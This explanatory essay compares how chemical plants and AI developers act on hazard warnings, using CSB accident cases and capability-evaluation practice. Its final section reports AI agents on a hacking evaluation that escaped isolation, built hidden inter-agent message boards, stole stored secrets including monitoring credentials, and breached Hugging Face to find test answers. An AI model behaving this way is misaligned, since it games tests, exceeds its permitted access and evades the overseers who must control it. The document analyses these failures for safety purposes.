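# Why Repeated Hazard Warnings Fail to Change Practice in AI Labs, and What Makes Them Binding

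## Warnings, process safety and capability evaluations

A hazard warning is information, available before an accident, that something could cause serious harm. Chemical companies get warnings from laboratory tests, batches that nearly went wrong and staff who speak up, and they have had decades to build procedures for acting on them. Developers of advanced AI models now produce warnings too, mostly by testing whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. In either industry, a warning can be accurate and documented yet change nothing. Much of the detailed evidence on how warnings fail comes from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The CSB can recommend changes but cannot issue fines, according to its *Modernize U.S. Process Safety Management Regulations* (2018).

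### How a reaction runs away

Many industrial reactions give off heat. The reaction vessel loses that heat through its wall, usually to cooling water in a surrounding jacket. A runaway reaction begins when the mixture produces heat faster than the vessel can remove it. The excess heat warms the mixture, which makes it react faster and produce even more heat.

As a reacting mixture gets hotter, the heat removed increases in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the cooling jacket, but the reaction rate increases exponentially, according to the CSB's report on an accident in Dalton, Georgia, *Toxic Chemical Vapor Cloud Release* (2006). *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a rule of thumb that the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

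Take an invented vessel with cooling water at 20 °C. The jacket removes 10 kilowatts for each degree by which the mixture is warmer than the water, and the mixture makes 100 kilowatts at 30 °C. With T for the temperature of the mixture:

heat made = 100 × 2^((T − 30)/10) kW

heat removed = 10 × (T − 20) kW

| Mixture temperature | Heat made (kW) | Heat removed (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 100 | 100 |
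| 35 °C | 141 | 150 |
| 40 °C | 200 | 200 |
| 50 °C | 400 | 300 |
| 60 °C | 800 | 400 |
| 70 °C | 1,600 | 500 |

The reaction makes heat as fast as the jacket removes it at 30 °C and again at 40 °C. If the mixture drifts up to 35 °C, the jacket removes more heat than the reaction makes, and the temperature falls back to 30 °C. Above 40 °C, the reaction makes more heat than the jacket removes, by a growing margin, until the ingredients run out or the vessel ruptures. A batch that reached 38 °C would still cool down and yield ordinary product, so inspecting the product would not reveal that the batch had come within 2 °C of a runaway.

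Runaway reactions can also go unnoticed for a while and then leave almost no time to respond. When the CSB tested the Dalton recipe in a laboratory, the reaction proceeded slowly for about 90 minutes, then the temperature rose by more than 260 °C a minute. At T2 Laboratories, a maker of fuel additives in Jacksonville, Florida, an explosion killed four people ten minutes after a call about a cooling problem, according to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The company was making its 175th batch, but the earlier batches were no evidence that the plant could survive a loss of cooling. By the time cooling failed, it was too late to redesign anything, so a warning about a reactive hazard is useful mainly if it leads to a change before the batch starts.

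Size also matters, because heat production grows with the volume of the mixture while cooling grows with the area of the wall. A vessel ten times larger in each dimension holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the wall area, which leaves one tenth of the cooling surface per litre. If the same mixture from the table is put into this vessel, with the same cooling water, it produces ten times as much heat at 30 °C as the jacket can remove. The heat production and cooling curves no longer meet at any temperature, so the batch never reaches a steady temperature.

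MFG Chemical in Dalton made this mistake in 2004 when it went from a 30-gallon test reactor to a 4,000-gallon production vessel (European Commission, *MAHBulletin*, 2016). If the two had the same shape, the larger one had about a fifth as much cooling wall per litre. MFG had also calculated its cooling needs from a later step in the recipe, leaving out the main reaction, and its operators then loaded all the ingredients at once. Toxic vapour escaped and drove more than 200 families from their homes, and 154 people needed decontamination and treatment.

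### The parts of process safety management

Process safety management (PSM) is the system of analyses, procedures and audits that companies use to try to prevent major chemical accidents. A 1992 rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also called PSM, requires such a system at plants that handle certain hazardous chemicals.

Four parts of it bear on warnings:

- A process hazard analysis is a structured study of what can go wrong in a process, and it ends in recommendations, which the rule obliges the employer to address.
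- Management of change is a review that must take place before anyone alters the chemicals, technology, equipment or facilities.
- Incident investigation covers every event that caused a major accident or, in the words of OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)*, "could have resulted in" one.
- An audit checks whether the plant follows its own procedures, and OSHA's *Process Safety Management Guidelines for Compliance* include corrective action as part of the audit itself.

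These parts depend on one another. An engineer who reviews a change will look up the last hazard analysis, and if nobody has updated it with the latest test results and investigation findings, the engineer will approve the change in good faith based on old information.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation runs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the fullest general description of the procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Because the report describes practices across the field, it is better evidence of what developers consider good practice than of what any one company does.

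A capability evaluation starts with a threat model. Developers and outside specialists describe how an attack might unfold, such as how a person with little training might try to make a biological weapon, and identify the steps that would stop most people. They then choose tasks for the evaluation. The cheapest option is to compare the new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A more direct option is to test a single obstacle, such as practical laboratory skill. The most expensive option is to simulate a large part of the attack, with some novices attempting the steps with the model's help and others without it. The difference in the two groups' success measures how much the model helps.

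The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability. A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill, but also because it refused, received poor instructions or had no tools. Testers therefore vary the wording of questions and try to separate refusals from real failures. A test on an early version may also reveal little, because the model has not yet gone through fine-tuning, the later training that shapes it for use. Weak elicitation nearly always lowers the score, so a hurried evaluation is more likely to reassure than to alarm.

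The testers then compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said in advance that it needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the threshold is half the tasks in a set of 20, and the model solves 11. If those tasks represent a larger pool of similar ones, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%, so someone has to decide whether 11 counts as reaching the threshold.

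Companies differ in who decides how to act on test results. The Frontier Model Forum advises separating the people who run the tests from those who build the model, and settling in advance who is accountable for decisions based on the results. Under most published safety frameworks, the policies that link thresholds to decisions, crossing a threshold leads either to a set of safeguards or to a second assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With a second assessment, the people who receive a bad result must make another judgement, often with a release date approaching.

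### Three kinds of warning

Warnings reach an organisation as test results, near misses or stated concerns, and people find different reasons to set each of them aside.

A test gives a numerical result that anyone with the equipment can reproduce, but a company may apply that result too narrowly. In 2012 D.D. Williamson, a maker of caramel colouring in Louisville, Kentucky, heated the ingredients of one product, Product 034, in a closed container, and the temperature and pressure rose sharply. The company enlarged the emergency relief valves, which let gas out before a vessel bursts, on the two reactors that made that product. In 2021 it installed another reactor, Reactor 6, with a valve opening less than half that size. The design team did not know about the 2012 test. Reactor 6 exploded in November 2024 and killed two workers. In the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan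 Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), investigators concluded that the sugar had decomposed. Most of the plant's products contained sugar, but the company had applied the 2012 result only to Product 034. An AI developer can make the same error by treating an evaluation as a finding about one model when the next model, or the same model with better tools, has the same ability.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It happens under real working conditions, which few tests reproduce fully, but because it ends well, people can take it as proof that their controls work. Before a 1998 explosion injured nine people at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, operators had trouble controlling the temperature in eight of 32 batches, as the European Commission reports, and the company analysed none of them. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a model that gets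 past the limits of its test environment and that staff catch before it does damage.

A stated concern is a person's judgement that something is dangerous, and it can come before any test or mishap. At Dalton, managers from MFG and its customer, GP Chemical, discussed the danger of adding the ingredients too quickly more than a year before MFG finished the procedure, but the procedure set no limit on how fast operators could add them. GP Chemical assumed that MFG understood the risk. Concerns are easily lost because they include no number to compare with a threshold and may exist only in the memory of the people who were in the room. Sometimes a concern can be turned into a recommendation for specific tests. In 1989 the research unit of the company that ran the Paterson plant recommended testing the reaction under worst-case conditions, according to *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents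 in selected CSB case histories*. Such tests cost little compared with rebuilding a reactor, but they happen only if someone orders them.

### What makes an action binding

A response to a warning is binding when it has a trigger set in advance, a named person who must act, a deadline, and an enforcer other than that person.

A hypothetical developer's policy reads: "If a model shows significant hacking ability, we will consider stronger safeguards." Its newest model solves 13 of 20 network-intrusion tasks. The policy doesn't define "significant," so staff will decide whether 13 qualifies after they have seen the score and know what a "yes" would require of them. A threshold of ten tasks, set before testing, would have already settled the question. The word "we" doesn't identify who is responsible, so each team can assume that another is handling the matter. If the policy instead required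 the head of infrastructure to disconnect the model from the internet within 24 hours, it would name a responsible person and set a deadline, and anyone could check the next day whether it had been done.

The enforcer is the hardest part to supply. If the head of infrastructure ignores the rule, someone else must be able to impose the cut-off or a penalty. The chief executive would formally pass the test, but one who has promised customers a launch date has reasons not to enforce the rule. An outside body with power over the release would have fewer reasons to let a violation pass.

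The Louisville plant lacked some of the four elements. After enlarging the valve on Reactor 3, the company listed updating the hazard study as an action, but the form's boxes for the action taken and the completion date are empty. The CSB also found that no employee was responsible for ensuring that the plant followed its process safety policies. The US Environmental Protection Agency had been an enforcer for a time. The company ran the 2012 test while under a legal agreement with the agency, and it tested no more than the agreement required. It let its improved policies lapse once government involvement ended. One plant is not enough evidence to show that any one of the four elements would have prevented the explosion, but the timing suggests that the enforcer mattered a good deal.

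An action can pass all four tests and still be wrong. A trigger of ten tasks out of 20 will sometimes stop a harmless model and sometimes let a dangerous one through. The usual remedy is a better trigger or more tasks. A vaguer policy would have the same measurement error, and people would also have to argue about what to do.

### Where the comparison with chemistry is weak

Chemical hazards follow known physics, and laboratories can measure them before anyone builds a plant. HSE's technical guidance describes a first screening test that needs only a few milligrams of material. Engineers can then use larger instruments that keep the heat in, as a plant reactor would, to estimate how fast a runaway reaction would develop and how big a relief vent it would need. After the Louisville explosion, the CSB tested the mixture in a way that an engineer could have done in 2021, with the same result.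 The largest release of heat began at about 117 °C, well below the 149 °C at which the plant meant to run the reactor. The pressure in the test reached 1,509 pounds per square inch, while the reactor was rated for 75.

Nothing comparable holds for AI, because each new model has different abilities, and those of an existing model change when someone gives it new tools or better instructions. Forecasts have been poor. Bengio (2025) noted in the January *International AI Safety Report* that OpenAI's o3 model had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The Frontier Model Forum calls its own account of testing methods a snapshot and adds that future models may have abilities that undermine the tests themselves, a problem that does not arise when measuring how sugar decomposes.

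Chemical tests can also give misleading results, but the errors are easier to find. *How to Accurately Predict Thermal Runaway* describes testers who overlooked how quickly small apparatus loses heat, and so missed a violent runaway. Better laboratory tests revealed it, and the researchers confirmed the prediction by letting the reaction run away in a full-size shipping tank. Poor elicitation also makes a model's capabilities look lower than they are, but no formula gives the size of the error, and a responsible developer can't check it by staging a real attack.

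These differences limit what AI developers can borrow from chemistry's measurements. They matter less for the handling of warnings, because the failures at Louisville and Dalton were mostly failures to pass on and use available knowledge. Before its first production batch, MFG searched only patents for information on the reaction, although published guidance already described the danger of scaling up. If chemical companies fail to act on warnings that a laboratory could have confirmed in days, AI developers should expect to do the same with some of theirs, since their staff can reasonably disagree about what an evaluation score means.

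An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it far faster than a chemical plant can replace a relief system. The company gives up that option when it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

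## Earlier warnings in reactive-chemical accidents

The CSB has also examined a much larger set of accidents, which matters because anyone could pick out a few like those at Louisville, Dalton and Paterson to argue that companies ignore warnings. The CSB later recalled that after it reported on the Paterson explosion in August 2000, some groups wanted new regulation at once and others thought the existing rules were adequate. It responded with a two-year study of reactive hazards, meaning the potential of a chemical or mixture to react out of control.

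### The 2002 study

For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the CSB searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news accounts, for uncontrolled reactions at US sites that make, store or use chemicals in bulk. It excluded transport, laboratories, mining and explosives manufacturing, and kept only incidents with serious consequences, such as an injury, major property damage or an evacuation of the neighbourhood. That left 167 incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people, and the 12 deadliest account for 67 of those deaths. The CSB published the list of incidents in *Incident Data* (2003).

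Only a quarter of the incidents happened in reactors. Runaway reactions made up 35% of the incidents, and contact between two incompatible chemicals made up another 36%. At a leather works in Whitehall, Michigan, in 1999, a shift supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the "pickle acid" that usually arrived at night and directed the driver to the wrong tank. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver.

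The study's percentages about causes are based on only the 37 incidents for which the investigators found such information, while its other percentages are based on all 167.

| Finding | Share | Number of incidents it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals covered by OSHA's PSM rule | 30% | 167 |
| Chemicals not covered by OSHA's rule | 50% | 167 |
| Coverage by OSHA's rule unclear | 20% | 167 |
| Chemicals not covered by the Environmental Protection Agency's accident rule | 60% | 167 |
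| Hazard already described in public literature | over 90% | 167 |
| Poor identification or evaluation of hazards | over 60% | 37 |
| Poor procedures for storing, handling or processing chemicals | 46% | 37 |
| Poor investigation of incidents or near misses | 5% | 37 |
| Reactive hazard previously unknown | 3% | 37 |

The CSB's 50% figure estimates how much a rule based on lists of chemicals would miss. It doesn't measure how often companies escaped the law, because the CSB compared the chemicals in each incident with those the rules cover and could not tell whether the rules applied to the process, which would also depend on quantities. The CSB also included incidents from before 1992, when there was no PSM rule to break. A list-based rule misses a lot because two fairly stable chemicals can react violently together, as they did at Paterson. The CSB recommended that OSHA widen its rule,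 less than a year after OSHA had dropped the subject from its agenda.

The most readily quoted finding, that over 90% of incidents involved documented hazards, is less certain than it looks. The investigators could not determine the type of hazard in 19% of the incidents. To get above 90%, they must have classed the hazard as documented in at least one incident in eleven without knowing its type, perhaps by looking up the chemicals alone. The smaller set of 37 incidents is consistent with the finding, since only one involved a previously unknown reactive hazard.

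Two years later, OSHA's seminar slide *CSB Study & Report* (2004) restated the finding as a much stronger claim, that in over 90% of incidents "the information necessary to have prevented the incident" was publicly available. A published description of a hazard helps only if someone at the plant connects it to what is in the tank. The supervisor at Whitehall could have looked up what happens when the two chemicals mix, but he did not know that he was mixing them.

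The CSB found signs that companies often did not try to predict dangerous reactions. Of nine companies that answered its survey, five rated computer tools for doing so "not valuable," although the survey did not establish whether they had used them. One company had built a database of more than 60,000 test results, but companies rarely shared detailed results, citing legal liability, trade secrets and the need for an expert to interpret the data.

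The 2004 accident at Dalton fits the same pattern. MFG had not reviewed published reports of two earlier runaway reactions, both with fires, during attempts to make the chemical it was making, according to EHS Today's *CSB Report*.

### Morton International, 1998

Morton International's plant in Paterson made Yellow 96, a dye for tinting fuel, by heating two chemicals together. The CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* traces what the company knew back to its research unit in Hounslow, England, where chemists saw in early trials that the reaction gave off heat. In 1987 Morton hired Brunel University to run a screening test, which showed that above 220 °C the dye itself decomposed and released a lot more heat. The chemists controlled the reaction by adding one ingredient in four equal portions and letting the reaction die down after each.

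The worst-case tests that the Hounslow researchers recommended in April 1989 would also have measured how fast the dye decomposed and how much pressure built up, so that engineers could size the emergency vents. In the same review, they recommended several alarms and a way to put cooling water directly into the reactor. The review went to Paterson by fax on April 28. Morton never ran the tests or installed the equipment.

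The staff in the United States did respond to the concern. Researchers at Paterson ran more experiments and concluded that they could reduce the risk of overheating by adjusting the temperatures. At a pilot plant in Ringwood, Illinois, staff made six trial batches of 80 to 425 gallons without losing control, and one memo stated that the problem raised by Hounslow "can easily be handled" by heating in stages. But the Hounslow staff had asked about the worst case, and the U.S. staff answered with results from ordinary batches.

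The Paterson plant also stopped using the four portions and loaded all of both ingredients at the start. It had a good reason, which was to reduce workers' exposure to a toxic ingredient. But operators could no longer slow the reaction by holding some of that ingredient back, and Morton did not assess the added risk.

Production began in September 1990. The plant's safety information package omitted the Hounslow recommendations and did not mention the decomposition, although Morton's own rules required the package to include such research. When a team carried out a process hazard analysis in January 1995, it answered the question "What if runaway reaction occurs?" with "Not Applicable." Team members later told investigators that they had not known about the Hounslow work. Four batches had overheated before the analysis, and four more did between the analysis and the explosion.

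| Batch | Date | What the records or operators reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1991 | 134 °C in a step with a limit of 110 °C; "cooling not controlling temp" |
| 5 | November 1991 | 120 °C during a hold at 108 to 110 °C |
| 14 | July 1994 | Above 150 °C for about 30 minutes |
| 15 | September 1994 | Above 150 °C for about 30 minutes |
| 18 | September 1995 | Above 150 °C for about 75 minutes |
| 28 | April 1997 | "cooling water of no use" during a hold at 110 °C |
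| 30 | October 1997 | Above 150 °C for about 30 minutes |
| 31 | March 1998 | Above 150 °C for about 45 minutes; operators' accounts put the peak at 180 to 200 °C |

Each time, the operators regained control and finished the batch, and management did not investigate. Operators did not always record high temperatures. One said he had told his supervisor about the problem, but no supervisor remembered being told. Several supervisors knew that batches had run hot, but they thought of it as a quality problem. The instructions encouraged that view, since their stated reason for staying below 160 °C was that "yield and quality will be lower." The temperature chart stopped at 150 °C, about where the process normally finished, so it could not show how far above normal a batch had gone.

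In 1996 Morton moved production from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels to keep different dyes from contaminating one another. It also made each batch about 9% larger. The new arrangement had about 10% less cooling surface per gallon. Morton's rules called for a management-of-change review, but nobody carried one out. Staff crossed out the old quantities on the instruction sheets and wrote in the new ones.

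By the CSB's count, 5 of the 25 batches before the change overheated, as did 3 of the 6 after it. Six batches are too few to prove much, because if the eight hot batches were scattered at random among all 31, three or more would land in the last six about 16% of the time. Still, a loss of cooling surface is a good physical reason to expect more hot batches, and a review in 1996 would probably have identified that loss.

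On April 8, 1998, the operators started batch 32 too warm, left the steam on too long and turned on the cooling water too late. One of them saw the temperature go from 190 °C to 260 °C in less than 30 seconds. The vessel's emergency vent had an area of 28 square inches, and Morton later calculated that it would have needed 116. Morton's engineers had sized the vent for a fire outside the vessel and never calculated the size needed for a runaway reaction. The pressure tests that Hounslow had requested nine years earlier would have supplied the data for that calculation.

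### BP Amoco Polymers, 2001

The company that made Amodel, a hard nylon, in Augusta, Georgia, had laboratory results on the plastic but had collected them for another purpose. During each start-up, unfinished plastic went into a waste vessel called the catch tank, where it normally cooled and hardened. On March 12, 2001, an extruder, the machine that finishes the plastic, failed to start, and more than twice the usual amount went into the tank.

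The plastic near the tank wall hardened, but the core stayed molten. The molten plastic slowly decomposed and gave off gas, while solid plastic blocked the vents. Early the next morning three workers began to unbolt the cover, unaware that the tank was under pressure. When they had removed 22 of the 44 bolts, the cover blew off and killed them.

Amoco, which merged with British Petroleum in 1998, tested Amodel in 1990 and 1994 to find out why residue built up in moulding machines, according to the CSB's *Thermal Decomposition Incident* (2002). In the 1994 tests, researchers heated the plastic to 335 °C for eight minutes, and it broke down at less than 0.05% a minute, or less than half a percent over the whole test. That much breakdown matters mainly for product quality, but the plastic in the catch tank sat there for more than ten hours. Amoco used the results in its product bulletins, and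 nobody applied them to the design of the plant.

The plant's staff had seen incidents of their own since 1993, when plastic overfilled the catch tank, entered the vent line and set so hard that workers had to cut the line. On other occasions, lumps of waste plastic burst and threw fragments a long way. Waste caught fire spontaneously in the catch tank, in a similar vessel beside it, and twice in a dumpster. Decomposition would have explained both the bursting and the fires, but the staff did not know that the plastic could decompose dangerously. Management treated the events as separate problems and had no system for finding patterns among them.

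The company also missed chances to reassess the hazard. In 1990 a hazard study team lacked the design information to assess the extruder fully and recommended a further study once the drawings were ready, but nobody did one. Operators later began sending material to the tank for 50 minutes at each start-up instead of 30. The material from the first 20 minutes was mostly water, so this roughly tripled the amount of plastic entering the tank. The company did not do a management-of-change review.

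Also in 1990, an Amoco engineer persuaded management to set up a laboratory for testing chemical reactions. The company provided staff and equipment, but no policy required its business units to use them, and the laboratory did little or no work on Amoco's own processes. When the engineer retired in 1995, Amoco gave the equipment to a university institute.

### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 was so small that warnings could reach its decision-makers almost directly. Its two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, developed the fuel additive and ran the company. Neither had worked with reactive processes before. The chemist made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported that the temperature never went above 193 °C. When the CSB tested the recipe after the accident, it found that a second, far more violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent began above about 199 °C,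 only about 6 °C above the highest temperature the chemist had reported.

The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat at one step, and T2 added cooling to that step. Batch 5 ran out of control, batch 10 got hotter than expected, and T2 kept adjusting the recipe and procedures. After batch 11, the engineer wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005 the company made its batches a third larger and kept them that size until batch 175 exploded in December 2007. The engineer was among the dead, and the blast injured another 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

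T2 acted on the warning, but its solution made every batch depend on a single cooling system. The company used that system's parts until they broke, and a drain valve had failed at least once since 2006. Earlier versions of the operating procedure included instructions for a loss of cooling, but the version in use in 2007 omitted them. The reactor's relief disk would open only at 400 pounds per square inch. The CSB calculated that a disk set to open at 75 would probably have released the pressure before the second reaction began.

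The CSB searched the literature and found nothing on the reactivity hazards of T2's process. General guidance on runaway reactions was easy to find, but the owners would have had to test at higher temperatures to discover the specific danger. T2 is therefore a difficult case for the view that, given the 90% finding, the literature nearly always describes the hazard.

| | Morton | BP Amoco | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
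| Warning | Test and review in the 1980s; eight hot batches | Tests in 1990 and 1994; fires, bursting waste and a blocked vent | Unexpected heat in batches 1, 5 and 10 |
| Who held it | Researchers in England; operators and some supervisors in Paterson | Product researchers; plant staff | The owners |
| What they did | Heated in stages; ran no worst-case tests | Issued product bulletins; made no lasting fix to the tank | Added cooling and adjusted the recipe |
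| Later change | Larger vessels with less cooling per gallon | Longer start-ups | Larger batches |

All three companies later made a change that reduced their safety margin. Plants change their processes all the time, and many that never explode would fit the same description, so such a change does not reliably predict an accident.

### What accidents can show about warnings

Investigators study plants where something has exploded, so they seldom see the warnings that other companies ignored without harm. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 plants handle a hazard already described in print, and that ten plants explode, including nine of the 900. An investigator would correctly report that 90% of the explosions involved a documented hazard, even though the risk of explosion was 1% whether or not the hazard was documented.

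No one has data on the plants that did not explode. The CSB calls its 167 incidents only a sampling and declines to infer rates or trends from them. Even the serious incidents were hard to find. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of them but did not label them as reactive, and companies had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency only a quarter of the serious incidents that occurred from June 1994 to June 1999. Near misses that hurt no one would be even harder to count.

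The 90% finding is more useful as a limit on what new research could have achieved. If the count is roughly right, discovering more hazards would have helped in fewer than one incident in ten. Preventing the rest required someone to find existing knowledge, apply it to a particular plant and act on it. This conclusion doesn't require a comparison with safe plants because it concerns only the accidents that happened.

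Morton's records are unusually valuable because they include warnings that ended harmlessly. Someone who predicted after every hot batch that the next one would explode would have been wrong seven times and right once. That success rate, one in eight, is probably far too high for plants in general, since Morton is in the record only because it exploded.

A warning can justify a test even if it predicts accidents poorly. Suppose a test costs $10,000 and the chance of an explosion is one in a thousand. If the test would lead the company to prevent the explosion, it is worth paying for whenever the damage would exceed $10 million. At least a dozen incidents in the 2002 study did more property damage than that, not counting deaths or lost business. The argument fails if nobody acts on the result, a real possibility given what happened to the Brunel test.

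Hindsight is a separate problem, because an investigator who knows the outcome also knows which memo to look for. In the CSB's *Hazard of Chemical Reaction "Not Recognized" At Former BP Amoco*, the lead investigator, Stephen Selk, said that the deaths could have been prevented if the new recommendations had been in place. He may well be right, but nobody can test this. At Paterson, the worrying memo from Hounslow had arrived alongside reassuring ones from Ringwood, and a manager in 1990 had six successful pilot batches to weigh against it.

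The 1989 fax, the operators' notes and the words "Not Applicable" are still strong evidence because they date from before the explosion and hindsight could not have influenced them. The vent was about a quarter of the necessary size, whether or not an explosion followed. Interview recollections, including the operator's account of telling his supervisor, are weaker evidence.

Judging companies by their own existing rules also reduces the problem. Morton required a review of changes such as the move to larger vessels but did not do one, which was a failure in 1996 regardless of the accident in 1998. The case against BP Amoco is less clear by this standard, because its review procedure covered hardware changes but not necessarily a longer start-up. The CSB also acknowledges that the detailed guides it cites on reactive hazards came out after Amoco had designed the process, although they drew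 partly on practices from the 1980s.

Some recommendations in the ignored warnings may also have been wrong. Hounslow wanted an emergency supply of cooling water that could go directly into the reactor. The CSB notes that water might have been unsuitable, because the process ran above water's boiling point and the vents would have had to handle the steam. If Morton had installed the water supply without first running the tests, the change might have created another way for the vessel to burst.

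## OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had already noticed related behaviour at least three times. Most of what the public knows about those occasions comes from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26, which includes a dated list of events.

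OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It ran them as agents, each working through a long task on its own with computer tools, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past their isolation and went to Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

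### From the first sighting to the restart

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | Who knew | What they concluded | What they fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | An internal team | No conclusion on record | No fix on record |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity | Security responders and on-call staff | It came from an evaluation, which could continue | No fix on record |
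| July 5 | An outage, then signs that someone had taken over a shared service | Incident responders | A serious compromise of that service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known weaknesses |
| July 19 | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | Security staff, then executives | By July 20, that OpenAI's agents had probably breached Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and restricted network access |

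About 46 days before the breach began, an internal OpenAI team first saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. At a chemical plant, this would count as a near miss. OpenAI doesn't mention a response in its account of the period.

OpenAI's chronology also lists earlier signs, such as a first message between agents on May 12. On May 26, agents in an unrelated project wrote files to Hugging Face's site, although OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the incident that Hugging Face later disclosed. Investigators probably found these events in the logs after the breach. If so, OpenAI could have known about them but didn't, which is a lesser failing than leaving a colleague's observation unanswered.

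On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They also recognised that the agents were using a shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI hasn't explained that advice. One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so activity that looked like hacking seemed innocent once the responders had found its source. Supervisors at Morton's dye plant similarly treated overheated batches as a quality problem. In both cases, people noticed the event but classified it as something that didn't require stopping work.

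A fair judgement of the on-call staff also depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If agents set off alarms every day, stopping for each one would make testing impossible. But this alert came with a diagnosis, which included agents communicating with each other in a way OpenAI had never intended. Stopping would also have caused fairly little disruption. When the outage interrupted the cyber evaluations a week later, OpenAI had them running again within about two days.

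The outage began late on July 4, after heavy use by the agents overloaded the shared service. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. The technical repair was quick. Responders took the service offline, and over two days OpenAI made repairs and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

OpenAI acknowledges, however, that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance at the time of the July 5 incident. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, on June 27, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders therefore had reason to see the incident as a flaw in one piece of software, when it was also evidence about how the agents behaved.

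OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses its staff knew about, but the agents found others. The extra cooling at T2 Laboratories was a similar fix. Such a fix is enough if the fault is confined to one place. At OpenAI, closing the known weaknesses did not change the agents' ability to find new ones or their tendency to look for them.

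### From the breach to its discovery

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the attack on July 16, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

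The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer concerned unusual activity inside its own research systems, which its monitoring tool flagged on July 19 at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. They needed some of that time to find out what was happening, but a procedure for pausing the runs first and investigating afterwards might have protected the secrets.

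On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had fully blocked the evaluation by the end of that day. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The team did find the July 19 activity, but Hugging Face had caught the intrusion into its own systems several days earlier. The statement did not mention the warnings of May and June.

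The public learned about the earlier events in stages. On August 5, OpenAI researchers revealed at the Black Hat security conference that agents had compromised the company's testing infrastructure weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Three weeks later, the technical report disclosed the late-May sighting and the on-call decision. Anyone who judged in July how OpenAI had handled the incident therefore lacked the facts that matter most here. The delay doesn't prove concealment, since investigations take time.

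### OpenAI's account of the missed signals

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." It did not say which signals or whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach.

News coverage has tended to make this admission sound stronger. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. That summary combines two events, because one team saw the behaviour in May and different staff may have made the decision about the evaluation a month later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) separates the two dates but similarly concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

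It is also uncertain whether acting earlier would have prevented the breach. OpenAI acted on July 5, but the agents were back on the internet three days later. Closing only the known weaknesses on June 27 might have had the same result. Suspending the evaluation until someone had explained the agents' communication would have been much more likely to prevent the breach, because the ExploitGym agents could not have attacked anyone while they were not running.

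A thorough response to the late-May sighting might have changed the model's behaviour as well as its surroundings. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board on July 8 ran on a model that it had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. Sabin notes that, in some training runs, models received rewards after using unintended methods, which can strengthen the habit. A response in July came too late to influence the model's training.

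OpenAI also concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. It has promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause the work, which suggests that neither was clear enough in June.

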